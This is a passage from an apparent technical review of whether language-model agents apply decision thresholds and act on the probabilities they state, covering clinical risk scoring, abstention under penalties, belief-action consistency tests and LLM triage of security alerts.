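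| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In the conditions without stated costs, the models were scored against a cost ratio of 4 that their prompts did not include, so those scores reflect how well each model's default behaviour happens to suit that ratio. The two conditions with stated costs allow a fairer comparison, in which reasoning added 14.9 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-5-mini. Even with both stated costs and reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers that the formula needs. Some of these choices may have been responses to details of the case, which the scoring ignored.

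Fine-tuning almost eliminated the errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtract the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 8, the expected cost of acting is 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 referrals, so the model should act. At a cost ratio of 20 it is 1.8, so the model should escalate. The trained model made the correct choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of task and cost wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It also made no errors on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training.

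When the researchers removed the tree's finding, the trained model did the same calculation but made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time on the two tasks the researchers checked. At very high cost ratios, an invented accuracy does little harm because the right choice is to escalate almost everything. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

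The most successful remedy therefore taught a nine-billion-parameter model to apply a rule that fits in one line of code: escalate if cost ratio × (1 − accuracy) is greater than 1. An ordinary program can do this without training, and it can stop with an error message if the accuracy is missing. The result is good evidence that a small language model can learn to follow a decision rule, but a poor reason to use one instead of a program. A language model could be more useful for working out the consequences in a particular case, such as how much harm a blocked payment would do to a customer, or for noticing that a case differs from those used to measure the accuracy. The experiment tested neither ability, because the correct choice depended only on the cost ratio and the accuracy.

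Fine-tuning is less reliable when it teaches only the final decision. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer factual questions only when its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. The training used only thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, but this one answered 17% at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to at least 93% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity still made it answer 93% of them. Moon's task was harder because the model had to estimate its own accuracy, so the written calculation may not be the only reason the Qwen model did better.

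Stating costs can also push a model's answers in the wrong direction. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models the records of 768 women and asked whether each had a high or low risk of diabetes. There was no narrow model, so the language models had to judge the risk themselves. The prompts stated the costs in three wordings, with a missed case costing from one-twentieth to 20 times as much as a false alarm. Answers should move towards "high" as missed cases become more costly and towards "low" as false alarms do. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording produced both shifts and kept the answers in the right order across the cost ratios. More often, a larger number moved the answers in the same direction whichever mistake it described.

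The models had useful information about the patients. A simple classifier applied to their internal activations separated women with and without diabetes with an AUC of up to about 0.83, as good as conventional machine learning on the same data. But the models failed to combine the risk with the costs. The researchers read each answer from the model's next-word probabilities, so the model could not reason in writing before answering. Stating the costs had also barely helped Qwen3.5-9B when it answered without reasoning.

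Other models do respond to stated costs. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) inferred cost ratios from language models' choices about which emergency patients to refer. These ratios rose and fell with those stated in the prompt. A company can test its own orchestrator the same way, by changing the stated costs and checking whether the implicit threshold moves by the right amount.

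### Published clinical cut-offs

Medical guidelines often set the thresholds, so a doctor only has to calculate a score and look up the category. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on one such guideline. The guideline uses a formula called SCORE2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Cut-offs that depend on age then divide patients into low-to-moderate, high and very high risk. Patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes, are assigned a category without the formula.

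The models read 30 invented case notes, each in Portuguese and English. They extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of omissions and false detections) between 0.97 and 0.99, but only 42% to 67% of their final categories were correct. Their agreement with a panel of cardiologists, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.40 and 0.69. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises a two-category error more than a one-category error. Eight clinicians who classified the same notes scored 0.52 as a group, so the task is hard for people too. However, six of the models made two-category errors, and none of the clinicians did.

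To find the source of the errors, the researchers entered each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet that calculated SCORE2 and applied the cut-offs. On the 20 notes where the formula applied, the models' own categories had kappas between 0.15 and 0.61, while the spreadsheet's had kappas between 0.85 and 0.90. With the spreadsheet doing the calculation, it hardly mattered which model had read the notes. The kappa for the weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

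The spreadsheet replaced both the formula and the cut-offs, so we can't tell from this improvement how much each contributed to the errors. Other results suggest that both contributed. The models' risk estimates were wrong by an average of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, usually too low, which can be enough to move a patient into a lower category. The models also assigned categories that contradicted their own estimates. Among the three models that gave a number for every eligible note, the category matched the number in 75% of outputs for GPT-4o, 77.5% for GPT-4.1 and 67.5% for Grok-3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest figure, 37.5%, but it gave a usable number in only 18 of its 40 outputs, so missing numbers may explain much of the gap.

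The prompt didn't include the formula or the cut-offs, so the models had to recall both from training. An orchestrator that receives the calculated risk from a tool and the cut-offs in its instructions has an easier task. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

A newer model had similar trouble with a much simpler rule. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the revised Geneva score, which estimates the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The score adds up points for eight findings. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. For example, a 72-year-old (1 point) with a heart rate of 88 (3), active cancer (2), a previous clot (3) and pain in one leg (3) has a total of 12, which is high. Seven findings are either present or absent and heart rate has three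 levels, so there are 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible combinations, and Heston and Hwang tested all of them.

When the researchers listed the findings and asked how much weight each should have, the model gave exactly the published points in all 20 attempts. They then described each patient and asked for a one-word answer: low, intermediate or high. One version of the description stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and said the rest were absent. The model classified every patient twice under each version.

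| | Present and absent findings listed | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients classified as low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Stated totals that were correct | 104 of 197 | 89 of 97 |
| Patients whose category changed between runs | 26.6% | 22.9% |

The prompt never named the score or told the model to use it, and the researchers didn't ask the model for the cut-offs. Some of the disagreement could come from a different but reasonable definition of high risk. A different definition can't explain why the same patient's category changed between runs, or why rewording the description made such a difference. In 2% to 3% of comparisons, a patient with an extra risk factor received a lower risk category than an otherwise similar patient without it, which no sensible choice of points or cut-offs would produce.

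When the model showed its reasoning, it named a Geneva score 91% of the time, so it usually identified the relevant rule. Most answers contained no total, so it is impossible to tell whether those errors came from the addition or from the cut-offs. The model may have skipped the sum because it was asked for a single word. A tool result that lists many negative findings could have a similar effect, so engineers should test an orchestrator with the exact format it will receive.

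### Rewards and penalties for answering

Another way to test thresholds is to offer points for right answers, deduct them for wrong ones and let the model decline to answer. If declining scores zero, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above

penalty / (penalty + reward)

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up with multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and general knowledge. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, a model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. With a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 11%. Each question had four options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being right and was worth making at the lower threshold.

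The six main models, all from 2024, did not follow these thresholds. In an extreme version with no reward for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, declining was always the best choice, but the models declined only 6% to 42% of the time on the hardest science questions. They also declined some questions when guessing was the better choice. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had the same rewards and penalties, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time in the extreme version. They could reason about the rewards and penalties but often failed to do so while also answering a question.

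Splitting the work into three requests helped. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer, given that confidence and the payoffs. Combining these steps in a single prompt did not help consistently. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, the average score on the hardest questions rose from −3.47 with a prompt that stated the payoffs to −1.31 with separate requests, but declining every question would have scored zero. Two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved with separate requests but still scored below zero. When the reward was larger than the penalty, separate requests lowered the average score because the models declined too many questions.

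Newer models do adjust to the stakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule and the resulting confidence threshold stated in the prompt. All four models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3 or 9 points respectively, each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

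When wrong answers are penalized, a model's score doesn't show whether the model misjudged its confidence or misapplied the threshold. A model that is wrongly 95% sure of an answer applies a 90% threshold correctly when it answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both problems in a group of models that included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models hardly changed how often they declined to answer as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, although the correct threshold rises from 9% to 99%. When the researchers used the threshold and the models' stated confidence to decide which questions to answer, all ten models scored higher on a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more. But every score was still below zero, which suggests that the stated confidence was too high.

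Moon tested whether models can apply a threshold when they don't have to estimate the probability themselves. Each prompt contained one of the model's own earlier answers, the probability that it was correct, such as 70%, and a threshold. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining, as an orchestrator does when it receives a calibrated score. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46.

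In a separate test without the supplied probability, Moon told the small models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this instruction raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with the same instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. An orchestrator that escalates many cases may likewise be reacting to the wording of its instructions rather than to the threshold, and only a test that varies the threshold can show this.

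## Whether actions match the probabilities a model states

An orchestrator may report a sensible probability and then base its action on something else. Suppose its log reads "probability of fraud 0.15, threshold 0.20, payment released". The model may have applied the threshold, or it could have reached the same decision without using the probability. A good calibration record doesn't show which happened, because a well-calibrated model can still ignore its estimates when it acts. Even a model that overestimates every risk can act consistently on its estimates.

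Researchers study whether a model's actions match its stated probabilities by collecting a probability and an action for many cases and checking whether the probability could have led to the action. In most of these experiments, the probability is the language model's own estimate, not a score from a narrow model.

### Two tests of a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, designed tests that work without access to a model's internals or knowledge of the costs it attaches to mistakes. They collect the data in two steps:

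1. Describe a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a disease.
2. In a new conversation, describe the same patient and ask for a decision: disease, no disease, or unable to decide.

The separate conversations stop the model from choosing an action to fit a number it has just written. The researchers know which patients have the disease, but the model doesn't.

The outcome test compares patients with the same stated probability. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. If the model acts on that probability alone, it should diagnose the disease in about the same share of the 30 sick patients as of the 70 healthy ones. If it diagnoses half of the sick patients but a tenth of the healthy ones, it must be using information that is not reflected in the stated 30%.

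The trend test checks whether choices move steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. The researchers sort the probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest. With two possible actions, they calculate the share of patients diagnosed in each group, and the margin is the smallest step from one group to the next. If the shares are 5%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 95%, the smallest step is 15 percentage points, so the margin is 0.15. A negative margin means the share falls from one group to the next at least once. With three actions, they give each action a weight for how much better it is when the disease is present, and search for the weights that make the smallest step as large as possible.

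A rational agent chooses by combining its belief with how bad it considers each outcome, so a patient's details can affect its choice only by changing its belief. If the stated probability were that belief, sick and healthy patients with the same stated probability would have the same chance of each action. A model that fails the outcome test therefore cannot be a rational agent that holds the belief it states, no matter how it weighs the outcomes or how much it dislikes risk.

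Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. An agent that picks its probabilities and actions at random passes the outcome test, because its actions are unrelated to the outcomes. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, some rational agent with the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. The model itself may work quite differently from that agent, and a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could also pass.

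### Results on four medical tasks

The experiment used real patient data for structural heart disease and diabetes. For fever and colic in children, it used probability models built by a pediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated each case five times. The first table shows how much the error in predicting the true outcome fell when they used the model's action along with its stated probability. If the model acted only on that probability, adding the action should not reduce the error.

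| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

A general statistical test showed a link between action and outcome in all 16 combinations, but its size varied greatly. Knowing the action improved prediction of the outcome by an amount clearly above zero in eight combinations: all four models on heart disease, GPT-5 with high reasoning on colic and fever, and Llama on colic and diabetes. In these cases, the model's actions contained information about the patient that its stated probability lacked. Any program that computes an action from the stated probability would lose that information.

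Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the link, and the estimated link grew in 15 of the 16 combinations. The recalibration method replaces each run of neighbouring probabilities with a single value, which may discard information and explain part of the increase.

The models did better on the trend test, with these margins:

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
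|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.192 | 0.042 |
| Colic | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.097 | 0.266 |
| Fever | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.148 | −0.011 |
| Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Nine margins were clearly positive, and only Llama's on fever was clearly negative. The largest margin was Llama's on colic, where Llama failed the outcome test. Its choices there followed its stated probabilities closely but also reflected something else.

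The zeros for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes are hard to interpret. A model that makes the same choice for nearly every patient will pass the outcome test and have a margin near zero, whatever probabilities it states.

### The costs implied by a model's choices

Researchers can also use a model's stated probabilities and decisions to estimate the costs that would best explain those decisions. Economists call these revealed preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated them for the same models and tasks. If p is the stated probability of disease, the expected cost is (1 − p) × false-alarm cost for diagnosing the disease, p × miss cost for ruling it out, and a fixed cost for declining to decide. These follow the same pattern as the expected costs of blocking, releasing or reviewing a payment.

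The method assumes a random-utility model, in which the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(−expected loss), so actions with lower expected loss are more likely but not certain. It then finds the losses that make the observed decisions most likely. Suppose that p is 0.30 and that the loss is 10 for a false alarm, 40 for a miss and 4 for declining. The expected losses are 7, 12 and 4, so the model would decline 95% of the time. If every loss were a tenth as large, the ratios between them would be the same, but the choices would be much noisier and the model would decline only 46% of the time.

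The researchers then counted how often each model chose the action with the lowest expected cost. They did this with the costs the model reported when asked, and with costs estimated from its decisions under three prompts.

| Model | Reported costs | Estimated costs: patient description only | Estimated costs: model's own probability added | Estimated costs: true probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
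| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models typically overstated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. Asking a model how it weighs the two errors is therefore a poor way to find its implicit threshold.

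The last column most closely matches the situation of an orchestrator that receives a calibrated score. All four models acted far more consistently when the prompt contained a probability. But the costs are estimated from the same decisions they are used to explain, so a high figure shows that a model acted as if it had stable costs, not that those costs were right.

Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the penalties implied by the models' decisions. With only the patient description, some models declined to decide in almost every case. With a probability, they decided more often, as if the penalty for declining had risen. The researchers had predicted how much the true probability would improve decisions if each model's penalties stayed the same, but the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they allowed for the change in penalties,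 the correlation rose to 0.75. An engineer who adds a calibrated score to a prompt may therefore change the model's implicit threshold as well as give it information.

### Contracts that a model can decline

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result before the next offer. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

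A model that only maximizes expected profit should accept any contract on which its chance of success is above 50%. A loss-averse model may use a higher threshold, and the threshold may depend on how much the model has already earned. Barkan and colleagues therefore grouped the contracts by the model's running profit and found the threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions for every model.

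The thresholds also show how much the models disliked losses. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

p × value of gaining $1 + (1 − p) × value of losing $1 = 0

If the threshold is 70% and gaining $1 has a value of 1, losing $1 must have a value of −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. All the models were averse to risk in this sense.

Decisions that were consistent with a model's stated probabilities still led to poor results when those probabilities were wrong, and every model overestimated its chances of success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its stated chances only slightly after failures, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose.

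The close match between probability and decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote the probability just before the decision and could have chosen the decision to fit it. Fitting a threshold afterwards also makes a model that rarely declines look more consistent. If it accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero classifies 95% of its decisions correctly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where it was available.

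### Bets, searches and challenges

Models look much less consistent when the probability and the action come from separate conversations. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events. They then gave each model $100 to bet on the same events at prediction-market odds. A model that puts an event at 70% when the market puts it at 40% should bet that it will happen.

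Most of the models could calculate the best bet from a known probability. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market price was wrong, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time. On real events, no model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. Their bets had a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the task that rewarded profits differently, so the models were betting on something consistent other than their stated probabilities.

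Seeing the market price does not fully explain these results, because a model that lowered its estimate from 70% part of the way towards a price of 40% should still bet on the same side, but bet less.

Another experiment resembles an orchestrator's decision to call a tool. The models answered trivia questions and could use a perfectly reliable search if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether searches became less common as confidence rose, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady relationship and 0 is none. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and some were close to 0. When a user told the models that their answer was wrong, they also sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they doubted.

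Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across all the experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17, although seven models are too few to estimate it precisely. A company therefore can't assume that a well-calibrated model will act on the probabilities it states.

### How much noise can explain

People also make different choices in identical situations, so a language model could have real beliefs and act on them while still showing some inconsistency. Random-utility models allow for this by adding noise to each choice. How much inconsistency can be explained this way depends on where the noise enters.

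Noise in a model's choices can't explain a failed outcome test. If the choices vary for reasons unrelated to the patient, they vary in the same way for sick and healthy patients, which can flatten the trend but can't systematically reverse it. In the experiment on implied costs, 18% to 39% of decisions didn't match the estimated costs when the model saw only the patient description, and these mismatches had to be attributed to noise. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, mismatches fell from 25% to none when the prompt included its own probability, so most of them were not unavoidable randomness.

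Noise in the stated probability is a better explanation for failing the outcome test. Suppose a model correctly believes that 100 patients have a 20% risk and another 100 have a 40% risk, but reports 30% for everyone. If it diagnoses only the second group, it will diagnose 40 of the 60 sick patients (67%) and 60 of the 140 healthy ones (43%). It will then fail the test even though it acted rationally on its beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, enough to move many cases across a threshold of 0.20. Noise could therefore explain part of the failure on the outcome test, but how much is unknown.

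Random error can't explain the worst betting results. If a model's underlying probability is above the market price, and error is equally likely to raise or lower the probability it states, the stated probability will still be above the price at least half the time. A model that bets against its stated probability in most cases must be responding to the two prompts in systematically different ways.

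Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested newer models with a method that allows for noise in the models' reports. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then estimated a single hidden belief for each case and checked how well it predicted answers they had held back.

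For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, a single underlying probability predicted the answers well. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief estimated from all the other answers. These models also followed the thresholds in their instructions most closely, while weaker models often changed thresholds when the same decision was worded as a bet.

The results are good evidence that the probabilities recent models state help predict their actions. This is consistent with the failed outcome tests, because a probability can predict most actions and still omit something that affects the rest. Yamin and colleagues also describe the failures as small for the strongest models they tested. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It assigns the costs and uses tasks with a known correct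 probability, so that researchers can distinguish bad estimates from poor decisions based on good estimates.

### What a logged probability can establish

A log can show a sensible probability next to a sensible action even if the probability didn't produce the action. Other details of the case may have led to both, or the model may have chosen the action first and then written a number to match. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would later abstain than of whether its answer was right. A close match between confidence and action may therefore mean that the number reflects the model's commitment to its answer rather than the strength of the evidence.

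A probability that appears late in a log could also come after the decision it seems to justify. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (short pieces of text).

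The model also sometimes failed to act on what it had correctly stated. In three examples, it reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in games, even when the models had stated those beliefs.

However, the written reasoning did influence the forced moves. When Okcu and colleagues replaced it with reasoning from another decision, the moves followed the new text. The tests for implicit thresholds intervene in the same way by varying a tool's score. If an orchestrator releases a payment at fraud scores of both 0.05 and 0.60, the score isn't determining the decision, even if the log quotes it correctly.

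Asking the model for its probability later in a new conversation is a poor substitute. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write. A new conversation can therefore produce a different belief from the one the orchestrator had when it acted.

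## Triage of security alerts, where most alerts are harmless

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its detectors produce far more alerts than its analysts can investigate, and nearly all are harmless. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, which generates the alerts, from screening, which selects the ones analysts should see. Language model agents have begun to do the screening. They usually receive a flag rather than a calibrated score, so they need a base rate to interpret it. Few of the survey's 87 core studies took place in working centres, and most experiments with agents use simulated attacks.

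### From detection rule to closed alert

Many detectors are simple written rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives the example of a rule that fires when someone runs certutil, a standard Windows program, with an option that encodes a file. Attackers can encode files to disguise stolen data, but administrators also have ordinary reasons to encode them. Each match puts an alert in a queue. A junior analyst or an agent then checks the surrounding activity and either closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior analyst. A person needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, according to *SherAgent* (2026).

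Practitioners attribute most false alarms to what *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) calls benign triggers, in which a rule correctly detects an event that has a legitimate explanation. The explanation is often outside the alert, for example in a maintenance schedule, which is a good reason to use an agent that can search for it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how rare real attacks are at an American supercomputing centre. Of 14.4 million alerts over about 20 months, 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from failed attack attempts, and the rest had no clear cause, except for 1,114 (about 0.01%) that came from successful attacks. A single compromised server produced 1,101 of these, and without it successful attacks would have accounted for fewer than one in a million alerts.

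A needless escalation wastes one analyst review, but a wrong closure lets an attack continue, and often no one looks at a closed alert again. If a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 needless reviews, the agent should escalate any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. Suppose 1% of a rule's alerts come from attacks. The agent can escalate these alerts without further evidence, but to close one it needs evidence that is about ten times as probable for a harmless alert as for an attack. If the rule's base rate were one in 10,000, the agent could close its alerts without investigating and would need evidence to escalate them.

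The system in *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) favours escalation, because it escalates an alert if any one of its agents does. Each agent checks one kind of activity against a written criterion, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time, or a risk score above 1,000 with recent activity. The system's reported false positive rate on cases from working security centres was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The risk scores aren't probabilities, so no one can derive the cut-off of 1,000 from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

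### How agents investigate alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built the benchmark ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded activity from a test network through a working alert system. It has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) come from an attack campaign. The agent being tested receives one alert at a time, can search the surrounding records, and must either close the alert or escalate it.

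The researchers compared five methods, all running on GPT-4.1 (2025). The simplest made up to three searches and then decided. Of the others, one searched step by step, one took a majority vote of three investigations, and two reviewed their own first decision in different ways. The simplest method did best but still missed 91 attack alerts (40.4%), while the worst missed 70.2%. Majority voting used more than five times as many tokens as the simplest method and missed 31 more attacks.

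The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations found nothing and ended in closure. Attacks made up 211 of these (18.4%), almost the same as their share of the whole sample, so finding nothing was almost no evidence either way. A search can find nothing because the agent looked in the wrong place or because the attack left no other trace. Four of the five methods also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing is the riskier decision.

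Self-review made the agents' decisions less accurate. One reviewing agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and the other corrected 25 but reversed 132. The first mostly turned closures into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 changes, it had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the information it already had. The second agent reversed escalations and closures about equally often, but the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

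Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work between three language model agents. The first investigates and commits to a conclusion. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the conclusion. The third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The third agent's instructions allow it to close an alert only if the evidence provides a harmless explanation for the activity or the investigation was thorough enough. They also describe a missed attack as much worse than a needless escalation, but don't quantify the difference. The agents report their confidence, but the system doesn't compare it with a threshold.

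AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The final agent overruled the first in 31 cases, each time correctly closing a harmless alert. In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven logins in three minutes were an attack, but the logins were consistent with a mail program reconnecting.

The debate between agents doesn't seem to explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. The other two agents cut false alarms from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance, and used more than five times as many tokens in total. Better instructions may explain much of the gain in detection. The researchers told the first agent that an empty search isn't evidence of a harmless alert and that the alert's own text may be the only clue. They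 had also refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same campaign.

The choice of model matters too. With AIDA's design, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the smaller set, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts. The experiment didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Precision when attacks are rare

AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of 1.2%. Of the 230 alerts it escalated, 218 came from attacks, so its precision, or positive predictive value, was 95%. This figure depends on the benchmark's 18% attack share. If only 100 of 100,000 alerts came from attacks, the same error rates would produce 97 correct escalations and about 1,170 false ones, for a precision of 7.6%. The false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 false alarms, so the precision in that case could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

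In *SIR-Bench*, a test from Amazon Web Services, an even higher share of the cases are attacks (475 of 794, or 60%). Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) created the cases from patterns in past incidents. Their agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. The table applies each system's error rates to lower base rates.

| System | Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision in its own test | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
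|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest method, ALERT-BENCH | 134 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 | 99% | 38% | 6% |
| AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | 218 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 95% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Amazon's agent, SIR-Bench | 461 of 475 | 85 of 319 | 84% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The simplest method's precision at low base rates is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm. The two tests also contain different cases, so the table can't show which agent is better. Still, it shows that precision in a test is a poor predictor of precision in use.

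Low precision can still be acceptable if it helps stop a serious attack. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, analysts would review about 13 of AIDA's escalations for each real attack alert, which would take two to four hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on stopping a serious attack, but the total workload may be too high. The supercomputing centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied had nine staff and about 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking. With a false positive rate of 1.2%, AIDA would escalate roughly 160 harmless alerts a day there, which would take 27 to 54 hours to review.

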